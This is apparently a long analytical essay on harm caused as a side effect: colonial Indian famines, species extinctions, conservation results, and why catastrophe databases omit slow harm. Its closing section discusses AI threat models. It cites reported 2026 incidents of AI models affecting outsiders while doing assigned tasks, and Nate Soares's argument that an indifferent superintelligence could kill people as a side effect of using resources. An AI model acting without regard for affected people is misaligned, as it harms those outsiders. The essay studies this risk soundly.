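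Roy doubts that historians can establish whether officials deliberately withheld relief, because nobody can read their minds. He thinks the state lacked the money, information and transport to do more. The relief in Bihar weakens this argument, because the same government had managed a large operation there three years earlier. However, the drought in Bihar was smaller and Burma's rice was easier to deliver. Officials in Madras could probably have saved many more people but chose to limit spending. The savings did not depend on anyone dying, so the deaths were a side effect. The policy therefore fits indifference, the third of Marcus's degrees.

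The rains eventually returned, and the government drew up famine codes, which set out when and how officials should provide relief. The codes did not prevent two more terrible famines in the Deccan before 1902. Roy credits the later decline in famine deaths largely to railways, which moved food to places where crops had failed. Roy also argues that a theory of colonial apathy cannot explain why famines ended under the same rulers. But famine codes and railways can save lives even if officials care no more about the people they rule than they did before.

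### Bengal in 1943

Japan's conquest of Burma in 1942 cut off Bengal's rice imports. The authorities then removed rice and boats from the Bengal coast so that Japanese invaders could not use them, and a cyclone and a fungal disease damaged the winter crop. The government and employers bought rice for workers in Calcutta's war industries, while other provinces restricted the sale of food to Bengal. Between December 1942 and August 1943 the wholesale price of rice in Calcutta rose from about 13.5 rupees a maund (37 kg) to 37 rupees, and two to three million people died in the famine.

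In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that a famine can happen without a large fall in the food supply. His analysis starts from a person's entitlement, meaning all the goods they can legally obtain with what they own, grow or earn. People starve when their entitlement no longer includes enough food, even if the shops are full. At Calcutta's prices, a labourer whose wages rose by a third could buy only about half as much rice as before. A sharecropper who kept part of the rice crop was better protected. Sen found that farm labourers and fishermen were among the worst affected.

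Sen estimated that Bengal had only about 5% less rice in 1943 than its average over the previous five years, and 13% more than in 1941, when there was no famine. Critics such as Mark Tauger think the crop statistics are unreliable and that the fungus caused a much larger shortage.

In 2019 the hydrologist Vimal Mishra and colleagues reconstructed soil moisture across India since 1870. They found that drought could explain most of the major famines but not the Bengal famine of 1943. This is strong evidence against a drought that year, but a cyclone or a fungus can ruin a crop even when the soil is moist. Sen's account of who starved holds even if the harvest was poor, because a shortage raises prices and the people with the least money are the first who can't afford food.

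Roy agrees that wartime food procurement was the main cause and that officials' attitudes mattered more than in the earlier famines. He puts much of the blame on Bengal's elected ministers, who refused to declare a famine and said speculators had caused the shortage. But Winston Churchill's government in London controlled the shipping, and it sent much less grain than officials in India requested. Leopold Amery, the minister responsible for India, wrote in his diary that Churchill had told him, "I hate Indians". Ships were scarce in 1943, so contempt was not the only possible reason for refusing the requests, but it may well have made refusing easier.

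Sullivan and Hickel go further and attribute the famine to a deliberate policy of reducing Indians' incomes. If officials let prices rise so that Bengalis would eat less and leave more for the war, they were using hunger as a means, even if they did not want anyone to die. If they bought what the war needed and ignored the effect on prices, both the hunger and the deaths were side effects.

In August 1943 a Calcutta newspaper, *The Statesman*, published photographs of the starving, which made the famine hard to deny. A new viceroy, Lord Wavell, brought in the army to distribute food that autumn, and a large rice harvest followed in December. Disease kept killing weakened people well into 1944.

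### Fifty million or 165 million excess deaths

Sullivan and Hickel also estimated the number of excess deaths in India between 1881 and 1920. They compared death rates that demographers had reconstructed from censuses with two different baselines, or "normal" death rates:

| Period | Deaths per 1,000 people a year | Excess deaths, compared with India in the 1880s | Excess deaths, compared with England in the 16th and 17th centuries |
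|---|---|---|---|
| 1881–1890 | 37.2 | – | 27 million |
| 1891–1900 | 44.6 | 21 million | 49 million |
| 1901–1910 | 39.9 | 8 million | 37 million |
| 1911–1920 | 44.2 | 21 million | 52 million |
| Total | | 50 million | 165 million |

In the 1890s, for example, the death rate was 7.4 per 1,000 higher than in the 1880s. In a population of about 285 million, that is 2.1 million extra deaths a year, or 21 million over the decade. The headline figure in Sullivan and Hickel's Al Jazeera article, *How British colonialism killed 100 million Indians in 40 years*, is near the middle of their range.

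The English baseline of 27.18 deaths per 1,000 is hard to justify. Sullivan and Hickel chose it because the economic historian Robert Allen had suggested that living standards in India and western Europe were similar in the 16th century. But people with similar incomes can have very different death rates if they face different diseases. Roy adds that India's population hardly grew before colonial rule, which implies that deaths roughly matched births. If there were 45 births per 1,000 people a year, there would also have been about 45 deaths, and on that baseline the decades after 1880 would show no excess deaths.

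Death rates in the 1880s may also be too high to serve as a baseline. *Pandemics and Historical Mortality in India* (Tumbe, 2020) suggests that the whole period from 1870 to 1920 may have been unusually deadly, and that the lower death rates of the 1920s and 1930s were a return to earlier levels. In that case, the true excess could be more than 50 million deaths. But Tumbe also notes that three of India's worst recorded droughts occurred in this period (1877, 1899 and 1918), so colonial policy may not account for all of the excess.

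Even the lower total of 50 million is an estimate of how many more people died than would have at the death rate of the 1880s, and the number who died because of British policy could be much smaller. The total includes deaths from the influenza pandemic of 1918, which Sullivan and Hickel say killed some 20 million people in India. That is nearly all of the 21 million excess deaths they calculate for that decade with the 1880s baseline. They cite Davis's argument that British grain requisitioning had left people malnourished and so more likely to die of influenza. This may be true of many victims, but influenza also killed millions of people in countries that Britain did not rule.

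## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares seven cases of side-effect harm. Some of the harm in the Soviet Union and the Congo was deliberate, and the climate may have contributed to the loss of the large mammals, so these cases are less clear examples than the others.

| Victims | Agent's goal | Route of harm | Did the agent need the victim? | Speed | When people noticed | What stopped it |
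|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocky Mountain locust | Farmland | Displacement | No, farmers wanted it gone | About 30 years | After it had vanished | Extinction |
| Island birds, tree snails and frogs | Transport, trade, pest control | Introduced predators and disease | No | Months to decades | Rats within about a year, the fungus after decades | Poison for the rats in 2006; the snail and fungus remain |
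| India's vultures | Healthy cattle | Poisoning | Yes, to clear carcasses | 10–15 years | Dead birds in the 1990s, human deaths about 20 years later | A ban in 2006, which some farmers ignored |
| Wildlife on farmed and logged land | Food and timber | Displacement | Mostly not | Decades to centuries | Gradually | Nothing so far, though higher yields slowed it |
| Large mammals | Meat | Harvest | Yes, as one food among several | Centuries to millennia | Probably not at the time | The animals ran out |
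| Chinese and Soviet peasants | Grain for towns, machinery and reserves | Loss of food | Yes, to grow grain | One to three years | Before or during the famine | Late relief and, in China, grain imports |
| People under colonial rule | Revenue, low spending, war supplies | Forced labour and loss of food | Yes in the Congo, less so in India | Decades in the Congo, a year or two in India | At the time | Scarce rubber and a scandal in the Congo; relief and new harvests in India |

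### What the cases have in common

How hard people tried to kill a species had little to do with how much damage they did. Nebraska fined residents who refused to kill locusts, but the swarms kept coming. Settlers who only wanted to grow crops then probably drove the species extinct. India's vulture population collapsed even though nobody was trying to kill the birds.

The damage depended on how much of an activity people carried out, and above all on where. Farms in a few river valleys harmed the locust more than farms across the rest of the plains did. In China, the famine was worse in provinces that grew more grain, because officials collected more there. When the by-product can breed, the scale of the activity is a poor guide to the damage, since a single boat can bring enough rats to overrun an island.

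The activity often hit a bottleneck, meaning a place, a food or a stage of life on which the whole population depended. The locust depended on certain valleys. Vultures from a wide area fed on the same carcasses, so poison in fewer than one carcass in 100 was enough to cause their collapse. Chinese peasants depended on what officials left them after the autumn collection.

Bottlenecks help explain why large numbers gave the victims so little protection. A large population protects a species well against local bad luck, such as a storm that kills every animal in one valley, but much less against a cause of death that reaches all the animals year after year. Trillions of locusts and perhaps 50 million vultures disappeared within a few decades.

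Warnings tended to reach people who lacked either the power to act or a reason to. In the Congo, villagers knew what the rubber quotas were doing to them, but the agents who could have eased the quotas earned more by enforcing them. Mao had the power to act on Peng Dehuai's warning, but doing so would have meant admitting that his campaign was failing. The main exception is India, which banned veterinary diclofenac only two years after researchers identified it as the cause of the vulture deaths, though most of the vultures had died by then.

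Even people who want to save a species can respond too late. Conservationists knew for over a decade that the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a small bat, was in trouble. *Inevitable fates?* (Smith, Ewen and colleagues, 2026) blames its extinction on indecision and delay. The Java stingaree, a small, plain ray from shallow water, had been on the Red List as critically endangered since 2006. According to *Too threatened to try*, researchers paid it very little attention before it became the first marine fish known to have died out because of people.

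### Who could stop the harm

The few people in Beijing who set China's grain quotas could harm the whole country by mistake, but they could also bring in relief and imports once they changed policy. Nobody had that kind of control over the settlers who ploughed the locust's valleys. A farmer who left one patch unploughed would have achieved little if all the neighbours ploughed theirs. A government can sometimes act on behalf of millions of people, as India's did with diclofenac, but it has to make them comply.

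Ending the activity also works better in some cases than in others. People can eat the next harvest once officials stop taking grain, but rats already on an island keep breeding after boats stop visiting. Habitat loss falls in between, because an extinction debt leaves time to restore some of the forest.

Human victims had options that animals lack. Congolese witnesses testified about the rubber regime, and their evidence helped end Leopold's rule. Peasants could try to leave a famine area, which is why it mattered that the Soviet government closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus. The rubber companies needed workers, which might have given the villagers some bargaining power, but armed guards and hostage-taking left them with very little.

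Protest and resistance could also make things worse, because people who get in the way can give even an indifferent agent a reason to attack them. A Belgian commissioner threatened the people of Inongo with extinction after they cut down rubber vines, and Soviet leaders treated missed quotas as sabotage.

### Most species have survived so far

These seven cases are well known because they ended badly, so they show how side-effect harm happens but not how often. They also cannot show which of their common features caused the damage, because species that survived may share those features. For example, the monarch butterfly still exists despite having a winter bottleneck much like the locust's.

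How rare extinction looks depends on which species one counts, and over what period. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates*, examined 31,865 species and found that those confined to islands had died out at about ten times the rate of the others. Other counts give a wider range:

| Group | Period | Share lost | Source of the counts |
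|---|---|---|---|
| Land vertebrates found on continents | Since 1500 | 0.3% of species | Zhang and colleagues |
| All species assessed for the Red List | Since 1500 | 0.6% of species | Wiens and Saban |
| Land vertebrates found only on islands | Since 1500 | 3.1% of species | Zhang and colleagues |
| Mammals | Past 126,000 years | 6% of species | Andermann and colleagues |
| Birds | Past 126,000 years | 11% of species | Cooke and colleagues |
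| Mammals over 45 kg | Past 130,000 years | 43% of genera | Hatfield and colleagues |

Recorded extinctions are also concentrated in a few kinds of place. Mongabay reports that Saban and Wiens found that almost a quarter of all island extinctions occurred in Hawaii, and three-quarters of continental ones in rivers and lakes.

A species or nation can survive and still suffer enormous losses. The total weight of wild mammals has fallen from about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s to 60 million today, according to the Weizmann Institute, even though few mammal species died out in that time. China's famine killed between 2.5% and 7% of the population. Looking only at survival would miss nearly all of this harm.

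The qualification "so far" also matters, because Zhang and colleagues report that 34% of the island species and 19% of the others are threatened with extinction.

For the human cases, nobody has made a comparable count of how often policies such as collecting taxes and grain end in mass death. Governments collect both every year, usually without causing a famine. Officials in Bihar prevented a famine in 1874, and far fewer people have heard of that success than of the disasters that followed.

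### Traits that predict extinction

To find out what protects a species, researchers have to compare species that died out or are in danger with those that are safe. Among island species, Zhang and colleagues found that a small range and a narrow choice of habitat were the most consistent predictors of risk. To avoid circularity, they repeated the analysis without the species that the Red List classifies as threatened partly because their range is small. Range size still predicted risk, and so did habitat, although the link with habitat was weaker for mammals.

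Larger birds, mammals and reptiles were also at greater risk. Large animals usually breed slowly and need a lot of space, and hunters often prefer them. Body size made no clear difference for island amphibians, and amphibians confined to islands were no more threatened than others. One likely reason is that the frog fungus has spread on both continents and islands.

*Can Macroevolution Inform Contemporary Extinction Risk?* reports that species with small ranges or large bodies were also more likely to go extinct before people existed, which suggests that human activity often harms species through weaknesses they already had.

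Zhang and colleagues lacked enough data to test the effect of slow reproduction directly. Schowanek, Sheil and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Predictors of extinction risk in large tropical forest mammals*, which covers 210 species at 64 forest sites. Over the past 130,000 years, mammals with large bodies and long generations were more likely to disappear. But among species that had not died out across a region, large, slow-breeding mammals were more likely to survive at individual sites.

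They suspect this is because most of their camera traps stood in protected areas, where threatened animals get special care. But protection made no significant difference in their model, perhaps because only eight of the 64 sites lay entirely outside protected areas. Another reason for the reversal is that the most vulnerable large mammals had already gone, so studying only the survivors can mislead as much as studying only the victims.

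Other traits predict risk less reliably. According to *Identifying species traits that predict vulnerability to climate change*, theory predicts a higher risk for animals that cannot travel far, but the traits that matter vary widely between studies. Torres-Romero, Allen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Ecological traits predict extinction risk of the world's traded carnivores*. Among 129 species, those that travelled farthest from their birthplace were the most likely to be threatened. Their results for reproduction and habitat were more typical. A one-standard-deviation increase in generation length multiplied the odds of being threatened by about 2.6, while the same increase in the range of habitats a species used reduced the odds by 60%.

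These traits would have given little warning about some of the seven cases. India's vultures bred slowly and ate only carrion, but they lived across most of the country. The locust bred fast, and its range in 1875 would have made it look safe.

### Useful, liked or remote

Farm animals show how much being useful to people can help a species. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that people and their domesticated mammals together weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, as much as all wild mammals, and now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The Weizmann Institute puts the growth in domesticated mammals alone at 400%. But usefulness protects a species' numbers, not its welfare, and only while people need it. Farmers stopped keeping most of their draft animals once they had tractors.

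Usefulness can also endanger animals that nobody owns. A farmer who slaughters every cow has no calves next year, but a hunter who spares a wild bear may only be leaving it for another hunter. Torres-Romero and colleagues found that bears were more likely to be threatened than members of the dog family, but their study included only traded species, so it cannot show how much of the danger comes from trade. Usefulness didn't protect India's vultures either, because nobody paid for the work they did for everyone, and few people knew how much it was worth until the birds had gone.

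Being liked by people helps some species that would otherwise be at high risk, but the Java stingaree lacked this advantage. Simkins, Sutherland and colleagues (2025), in *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species*, found that birds and mammals with longer generations were more likely to have growing populations, which is surprising because these species breed slowly. They suggest this is because conservationists give more money and attention to large animals, such as the European bison, which tend to have long generations.

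Remoteness protects a species until people or the animals they bring arrive. Some of the last *Partula* snails live on high peaks that few wolf snails reach, and governments tend to put protected areas in remote places that already face little pressure. But animals on remote islands have often lost their defences against predators by the time a ship brings rats.

### What a little concern achieves

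People spend more than $121 billion a year on conservation, roughly a thousandth of the world's economic output. Very little of that goes to particular species. *Who gets the lion's share?* (2025), a University of Hong Kong summary of research on international funding, gives a total of $1.93 billion over 25 years for nearly 15,000 projects, or about $77 million a year.

The $121 billion figure comes from *The Positive Impact of Conservation Action* (Langhammer, Bull and colleagues, 2024), which combined 186 studies to test whether conservation works. The studies contained 665 trials, each comparing changes in wildlife or habitat under conservation with what would have happened without it.

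| Result under conservation | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Improved, and did better than with no action | 45.4% |
| Declined, but more slowly than with no action | 20.6% |
| No difference | 1.8% |
| Improved, but less than with no action | 11.6% |
| Declined, and did worse than with no action | 20.6% |

Conservation worked better than doing nothing in two-thirds of the trials and worse in almost a third. Removing or controlling invasive species had the largest average effect, about five times that of protected areas. Some of the failures were themselves side effects. In the United States, herbicide meant for invasive plants harmed native wildflowers, and in India, workers who pulled out invasive algae helped them spread.

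The trials may somewhat overstate how well conservation works. Langhammer and colleagues found little sign that researchers had held back bad results, but the trials exclude projects that nobody evaluated, which may well be the worst run. Half of the studies came from western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. There were too few trials of pollution control to judge it separately, so we can learn little from the average about cases like the vultures.

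Smith and colleagues looked at species much closer to extinction. They identified 141 birds and mammals that had fallen below 50 wild individuals at some point since 1950 and had had enough time to recover or die out. Conservationists had intervened directly for 51 of these, for example by removing predators or breeding animals in captivity. Of those species, 31 (61%) recovered to at least 100 individuals and six died out. Of the other 90, only two recovered and 33 died out. Laws and reserves alone were not clearly linked to recovery.

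Conservationists may have chosen the easier cases, which would exaggerate the benefit, but a gap of 61% against 2% is hard to explain by selection alone. Some of the 90 may also never have been as rare as assessors feared. The link between direct action and recovery still held, though, when Smith and colleagues randomly removed half of the species that were still critically endangered and had received no direct help.

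*Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* cites an estimate that, without conservation, extinction rates for birds and mammals in general would have been 2.9 to 4.2 times as high. The estimate relies on experts' opinions about what would otherwise have happened. *Measuring trends in extinction risk* reports a smaller effect on a broader measure, the status of land vertebrates, which would have worsened at least a fifth faster between 1980 and 2008 without conservation. The two results are compatible because saving a few species that are close to extinction can greatly reduce extinctions while hundreds of others continue to decline.

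Simkins and colleagues found the same imbalance. Since 1980, 1,220 species of amphibians, birds and mammals have moved into a worse Red List category and only 201 into a better one. Twenty-five species went from "least concern" to "critically endangered", and none went the other way.

In the simple model of an indifferent optimizer, even a small weight on the victims' welfare can change a decision when sparing them barely hinders the optimizer's goal. Conservation supports this only indirectly, because the people who rescue a bird are usually not the ones who cleared its forest. The rescuers also have to keep working against whatever made the bird rare. The Mauritius kestrel recovered from four wild birds in 1974 to between 350 and 500 in the late 1990s, but by 2021 it had fallen below 250 again.

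## Why slow side-effect harm is missing from catastrophe statistics

To estimate how often catastrophes happen, forecasters such as the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt start with lists of past events. The main databases of disasters and wars have no entry for the deaths that followed the loss of India's vultures. Everyday air pollution contributes to almost eight million deaths a year, but the only entry for air pollution covers a few days in London in 1952. If the death estimates are even roughly right, both harms are far above the minimum size for inclusion. They are missing because the databases record events, and slow harm rarely has a clear start, a clear end or victims whose deaths anyone traces to it.

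### How a disaster or war gets into a database

EM-DAT, run by the University of Louvain in Belgium, has more than 27,000 disaster records going back to 1900. Its *General Definitions and Concepts* describes a disaster as an "unforeseen and often sudden event". Under its *Entry Criteria*, an event must also kill at least ten people, affect at least 100, or lead to an emergency declaration or a call for international assistance. PreventionWeb's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis* calls these numbers arbitrary, since a lightning strike that killed nine people in a village of 90 could fail to qualify.

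Staff also assign each disaster a type, such as a flood or an industrial explosion, and publish it only when at least two sources confirm that it qualifies. According to the database's manual, EM-DAT (2023), last updated in November 2026, every entry needs a start year, but staff can leave the month and day blank for slow disasters such as droughts. The death toll counts missing people and deaths "directly attributed" to the disaster.

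The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden records organised violence. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) defines an event as an incident in which an organised group uses armed force and directly kills at least one person at a specific place and date. A conflict involving a government counts as active if fighting between two opponents kills at least 25 people in a calendar year.

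Pettersson (2026), in *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook*, gives the example of fighting that kills 30 people. If it lasts from June to September, the year counts as a year of conflict. If it lasts from November to February, each year may have fewer than 25 deaths, in which case the dataset records no conflict. Dividing the deaths between opponents has the same effect. A government that fights two rebel groups, with 20 deaths in each fight, has no recorded conflict that year, although 25 deaths in a fight with one group would be enough.

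The Correlates of War project has a much higher threshold. Its *COW Typology of War* defines war as sustained combat between organised armed forces that causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. Such a threshold can affect the recorded death counts. The documentation for *cow_war_inter*, a version of the project's data, warns that ten wars have suspicious totals of exactly 1,000 or 1,001 battle deaths. Perhaps researchers who believed that a conflict was a war gave it just enough deaths to qualify.

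| | EM-DAT | UCDP | Correlates of War |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Natural hazards and unintended accidents | Organised armed violence | Sustained combat between armed forces |
| Minimum size | 10 deaths, 100 people affected, an emergency declaration or an appeal for aid | 25 deaths in a calendar year | 1,000 battle deaths in 12 months |
| Start and end | Start year required, other dates optional | From the first battle death until fighting stops for at least a calendar year or falls below 25 deaths | First and last battle, in the data on pairs of states |
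| Deaths counted | Missing people and deaths directly attributed to the disaster | Soldiers and civilians whom armed force kills directly | Armed personnel only, including deaths from disease |

### Deaths that nobody attributes to the event

Every Casualty Counts' *Direct and indirect conflict deaths* describes an indirect death as one that can be linked to a conflict but was not directly caused by violence, such as when a sick person dies because fighting blocks the way to a hospital. The Correlates of War project counts soldiers who die of disease in a war but no civilians, according to the *HCD codebook*, which uses the project's threshold. UCDP counts civilians killed in the crossfire, but its *UCDP Battle-related Deaths Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) excludes deaths from disease and starvation. A civilian who starves because of a war therefore appears in neither count.

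Disasters raise the same problem. Srikanth and Petley discuss a person who died of a snakebite during a typhoon, after a reservoir failed and floods reportedly delayed medical care. A death registry would record the underlying cause, which might be the snakebite, while a disaster database would link the death to the typhoon, and both records could be correct.

EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* acknowledges that sources report indirect deaths less often, even though these sometimes outnumber direct ones. After a flood, for example, more people may die of disease than drown. The database also misses deaths from drought for this reason. Its managers warn users never to treat a blank cell as proof that a disaster did no harm, but adding up the column of deaths in effect counts blanks as zeros.

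### Where the vulture deaths and air pollution drop out

EM-DAT would not have recorded the estimated 100,000 or so extra deaths a year after the vultures' collapse, although its minimum is only 10 deaths. The database has no disaster type for a small rise in deaths from many ordinary causes. A sudden outbreak of rabies or cholera could have been entered as an epidemic, but without any mention of vultures. Even with a suitable type, EM-DAT would have left the deaths out because it requires two sources and direct attribution, and no source at the time attributed any deaths to the missing birds. UCDP and Correlates of War exclude the deaths because nobody used armed force.

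Air pollution is a much larger omission. The Health Effects Institute estimated in *State of Global Air 2025* that it contributed to 7.9 million deaths in 2023, including 4.9 million from outdoor fine particles. Much of the pollution comes from people burning fuel for heat, cooking, transport and electricity. The deaths are a side effect, since a power station would produce as much electricity if nobody breathed its smoke.

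EM-DAT's *Disaster Classification System* lists industrial poisoning of the air as a type of industrial accident, so a gas leak can qualify but the smoke from a power station that works as designed does not. UCDP's definition of arms includes fire and water as well as guns, but only when a group uses them to fight.

The 1952 London smog is EM-DAT's only entry under fog. For five days that December, cold, still air trapped coal smoke over the city, and officials soon attributed about 4,000 deaths to the smog. Coal smoke also harmed Londoners in other winters, but this episode had a definite start, end and location because of the fog.

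The disaster database EM-DAT includes heatwave deaths even though researchers have to estimate them statistically. They can do this because a heatwave has dates, which lets them compare deaths during it with the usual number. The Standard's *Climate change fuels disasters, but deaths don't add up* reports that EM-DAT attributes 66,825 deaths to heatwaves in 2024. The figures rose sharply after the Covid-19 pandemic because researchers, especially in Europe, had made more data available. A model of all heat-related deaths, including those outside recorded heatwaves, gives about 546,000 a year, roughly eight times the 2024 figure.

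Lowering the size thresholds would therefore do little to close the gap. It would add thousands of small floods and skirmishes but still leave out most deaths from air pollution.

### Large famines are often recorded

Some slow harm is recorded. The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Drivers and Triggers of Famine* covers 83 famines between 1870 and 2022 that each killed more than 100,000 people, and codes their causes. Researchers are still finding more, and the foundation's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025) describes a revision that added 21 famines, 14 of them from the 19th and 20th centuries. The annex also concludes that climate rarely causes famine without war or government policy.

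Even a list of famines depends on disputed estimates. The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2024) reports more than 100,000 excess deaths for the Bihar famine of 1873–1874, although British officials are widely credited with preventing that famine.

The EM-DAT database now files most famines under drought, with famine as an optional extra label. In 2023 its managers removed a separate category containing 14 entries for major famines not caused mainly by drought. Those entries survive in an older copy. A forecaster who downloads the current version will find famines classified mainly by weather, and may miss the ones in which governments did most of the harm.

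A forecaster can fill this gap by adding a list of famines, but nobody keeps a similar list of deaths from the loss of scavengers, river pollution or other slow harms.

### How the boundaries of an event change the statistics

Researchers often describe a heavy tail with a tail exponent, a. Above a threshold of m deaths, the share of events that kill at least x people is (m/x)^a. A lower exponent means that very large events are more common. For n events with death tolls x₁ to xₙ, the standard estimate is:

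a = n ÷ [ln(x₁/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)]

Take an invented record with a threshold of 10,000 deaths. It contains nine sudden disasters: five that killed 20,000 people each, three that killed 50,000 and one that killed 200,000. Over the same 20 years, pollution killed two million people, spread evenly over the years and across five countries. The record looks very different depending on how researchers enter the pollution:

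| How researchers enter the pollution | Events above the threshold | Largest event | Tail exponent | Predicted share of events that kill at least a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 9 | 200,000 | 0.80 | 2.5% |
| As one event | 10 | 2,000,000 | 0.60 | 6.2% |
| By year | 29 | 200,000 | 0.51 | 9.7% |
| By country and year | 109 | 200,000 | 1.35 | 0.2% |
| By country and quarter | 9 | 200,000 | 0.80 | 2.5% |

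The pollution kills the same two million people in every row. Splitting those deaths by year reduces the largest event to a tenth of its size, but makes the fitted tail heavier because it adds 20 events that are each ten times the threshold. Splitting them by country as well produces 100 events that are each only twice the threshold, so the fitted tail becomes much lighter. Splitting them further by quarter leaves only 5,000 deaths in each event, which is below the threshold, so the pollution no longer appears in the record.

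Merging the 100 national yearly tolls into one event has the opposite effect, raising the predicted share of million-death events about thirtyfold.

A careful analyst would notice that 20 identical death tolls do not look heavy-tailed and might reject the fit. But real pollution deaths vary from year to year, and mixing them with other disasters can hide the poor fit.

### What fits to war deaths assume

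Two well-known studies estimate tails of this kind for wars. Aaron Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, used Correlates of War data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, he found an exponent of 1.53, which is 0.53 under the definition used here. With that exponent, about three in ten wars that kill at least a given number of people kill at least ten times that number.

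Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied wars from the past 2,000 years. They adjusted death tolls for world population and took into account that a war cannot kill more people than exist. They found that the average toll in the historical record considerably understates the true average, as short records of heavy-tailed harm usually do.

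Both studies assume that the size of one war doesn't help predict the size of the next. Splitting a slow harm into yearly events breaks this assumption, because last year's pollution deaths are a very good predictor of this year's. Splitting also makes the estimated exponent look more precise than it is. Its standard error is roughly a/√n, so in the invented record it falls from 0.19 to 0.09 when one event becomes 20 yearly ones, even though the split adds no information.

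Cirillo and Taleb recognised that the names of wars are poor guides to where one event ends and another begins, so they divided conflicts into units of at most 25 years. The Mongol conquests, for example, became several events. Under the same rule, 25 years of air pollution at the 2023 rate would count as one event with almost 200 million deaths, whereas a calendar-year rule would make 2023 an event with 7.9 million. Neither unit is more natural than the other, because people burn fuel continuously.

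The fits also assume a stable process, meaning that the chances of wars of different sizes stayed the same throughout the period. This is uncertain even for wars, since Clauset found that the relative peace between states since 1945 had not yet lasted long enough to show that the underlying risk had changed. For pollution, the assumption is false, because the number of deaths changes as people switch fuels, move to cities and live longer. Recording also changes. EM-DAT's managers strongly advise against using pre-2000 data to study trends, because reporting has improved so much.

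Finally, both studies fit the tail only above a threshold. A war is usually measured against that threshold as a whole, but whether a slow harm exceeds it can depend on how long a period is counted.

The fits can still be accurate for war, where unusually high death tolls are rare extremes. But a slow harm can kill as many people by continuing at an ordinary rate for decades. An analyst could treat each slow process as one event and fit a tail to the total death tolls, but there would be few processes to study, and the totals for those still under way would be incomplete.

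### Measures that do not need an event

Excess mortality, the measure behind the famine death tolls, can capture deaths that nobody attributed to the cause at the time. In the London smog, officials blamed influenza for many of the extra deaths in early 1953. Michelle Bell and Devra Davis argued in 2001 that influenza could explain only some of them and put the toll at about 12,000, three times the early figure. The method works best for sudden harm, because deaths from a harm that continues for decades become part of the normal death rate.

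Burden-of-disease studies can measure steady harm because they compare people with different levels of exposure instead of comparing one period with another. Suppose everyone in a city breathes polluted air that multiplies the risk of death by 1.25. The share of deaths due to pollution is then (1.25 − 1)/1.25, or 20%, so 2,000 of every 10,000 deaths would not have happened that year in clean air. Researchers use this method to produce estimates such as the 7.9 million. They cannot identify which 2,000 people the pollution killed, and in most cases it was one cause among several. These studies also count the years of healthy life lost, so the death of a child counts for more than that of a frail 90-year-old.

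In 1969 the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung defined violence more broadly, as whatever makes people's lives worse than they could be. On his account, a death from tuberculosis in the 18th century was not violence, because nobody could have prevented it, but such a death today may be. He called the harm structural violence when no particular person commits it. In 1971 Galtung and Tord Høivik proposed measuring it by the years of life people lose compared with what is attainable.

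In a stable population of N people with a life expectancy of E years, about N/E die each year. For ten million people with a life expectancy of 50, that is 200,000 deaths. If a life expectancy of 75 were attainable, structural violence would account for about 67,000 of those deaths, because only about 133,000 people would die each year then. In 1976, Gernot Köhler and Norman Alcock used this kind of calculation to estimate that structural violence caused 14 to 18 million deaths worldwide in 1965.

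This measure includes slow harm but cannot separate it from other causes of early death. The 67,000 deaths could include victims of a polluting factory, a corrupt health ministry and a disease that nobody has yet had time to control. To count deaths as side-effect harm, an analyst also has to show that some agent's actions caused them.

In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon describes slow violence as "a violence that occurs gradually and out of sight", such as the effects of toxic waste or a changing climate. He argues that it attracts little attention because news organisations and politicians respond to spectacular events, and because many of its victims are poor people with little influence. His idea helps researchers decide where to look for such harm, but it does not provide a way to count deaths.

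### Choosing what would have happened otherwise

All the numerical measures require a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of how many people would have died without the harm. Nobody can observe this baseline, so an analyst who wants a large death toll can choose one that produces it. In Galtung and Høivik's approach, lowering the attainable life expectancy in the example from 75 to 65 years would reduce the toll from 67,000 to 46,000.

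Even analysts who aren't trying to exaggerate can reach very different estimates. In 2022 the World Health Organization estimated that Germany had 195,000 excess deaths in the first two years of the Covid-19 pandemic. It cut the figure to 122,000 after revising the number of deaths it would have expected without the pandemic.

Counting only direct deaths does not avoid the problem, because it assumes that all the other victims would have died anyway. For a drought, or a war that destroys hospitals, an uncertain positive number is usually a better estimate of indirect deaths than zero.

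Analysts can limit how much their own choices affect an estimate by choosing a baseline before they see the results, publishing results for several baselines, and comparing the people harmed with similar people who were not. Even then, their choices still have some effect, as the range of estimates in the study of India's vultures shows.

The objection matters more when the reasonable estimates include zero. Richard Burnett and colleagues estimated in 2018 that outdoor fine particles caused 8.9 million deaths in 2015, while the standard method gave 4.0 million. The estimates differ mainly because of disagreements about the risk at high levels of pollution and which causes of death to include, but both are far above zero. For colonial India, however, the reasonable estimates of excess deaths include zero.

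## Which kind of harm a misaligned AI would cause

Catastrophe records omit most slow harm that occurs as a side effect. How much this matters for AI depends on what a misaligned system would do. War records are a fair guide if it would attack people, accident records are if it would malfunction, and the history of extinctions is if it would use up the resources people need to live. Writers on AI disagree about which of these is most likely. In the incidents that the AI company Anthropic reported in 2026, its models affected outsiders while pursuing tasks people had assigned.

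### Why almost any goal could compete with people

Nate Soares makes the side-effect argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of the dangers of AI. His argument assumes an AI that is far more capable than people and gives no weight to their welfare. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and matter, and people's bodies, food and surroundings contain both. In a 2025 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Soares said "we tend to die as a side effect" if such systems use the world's resources for their own ends.

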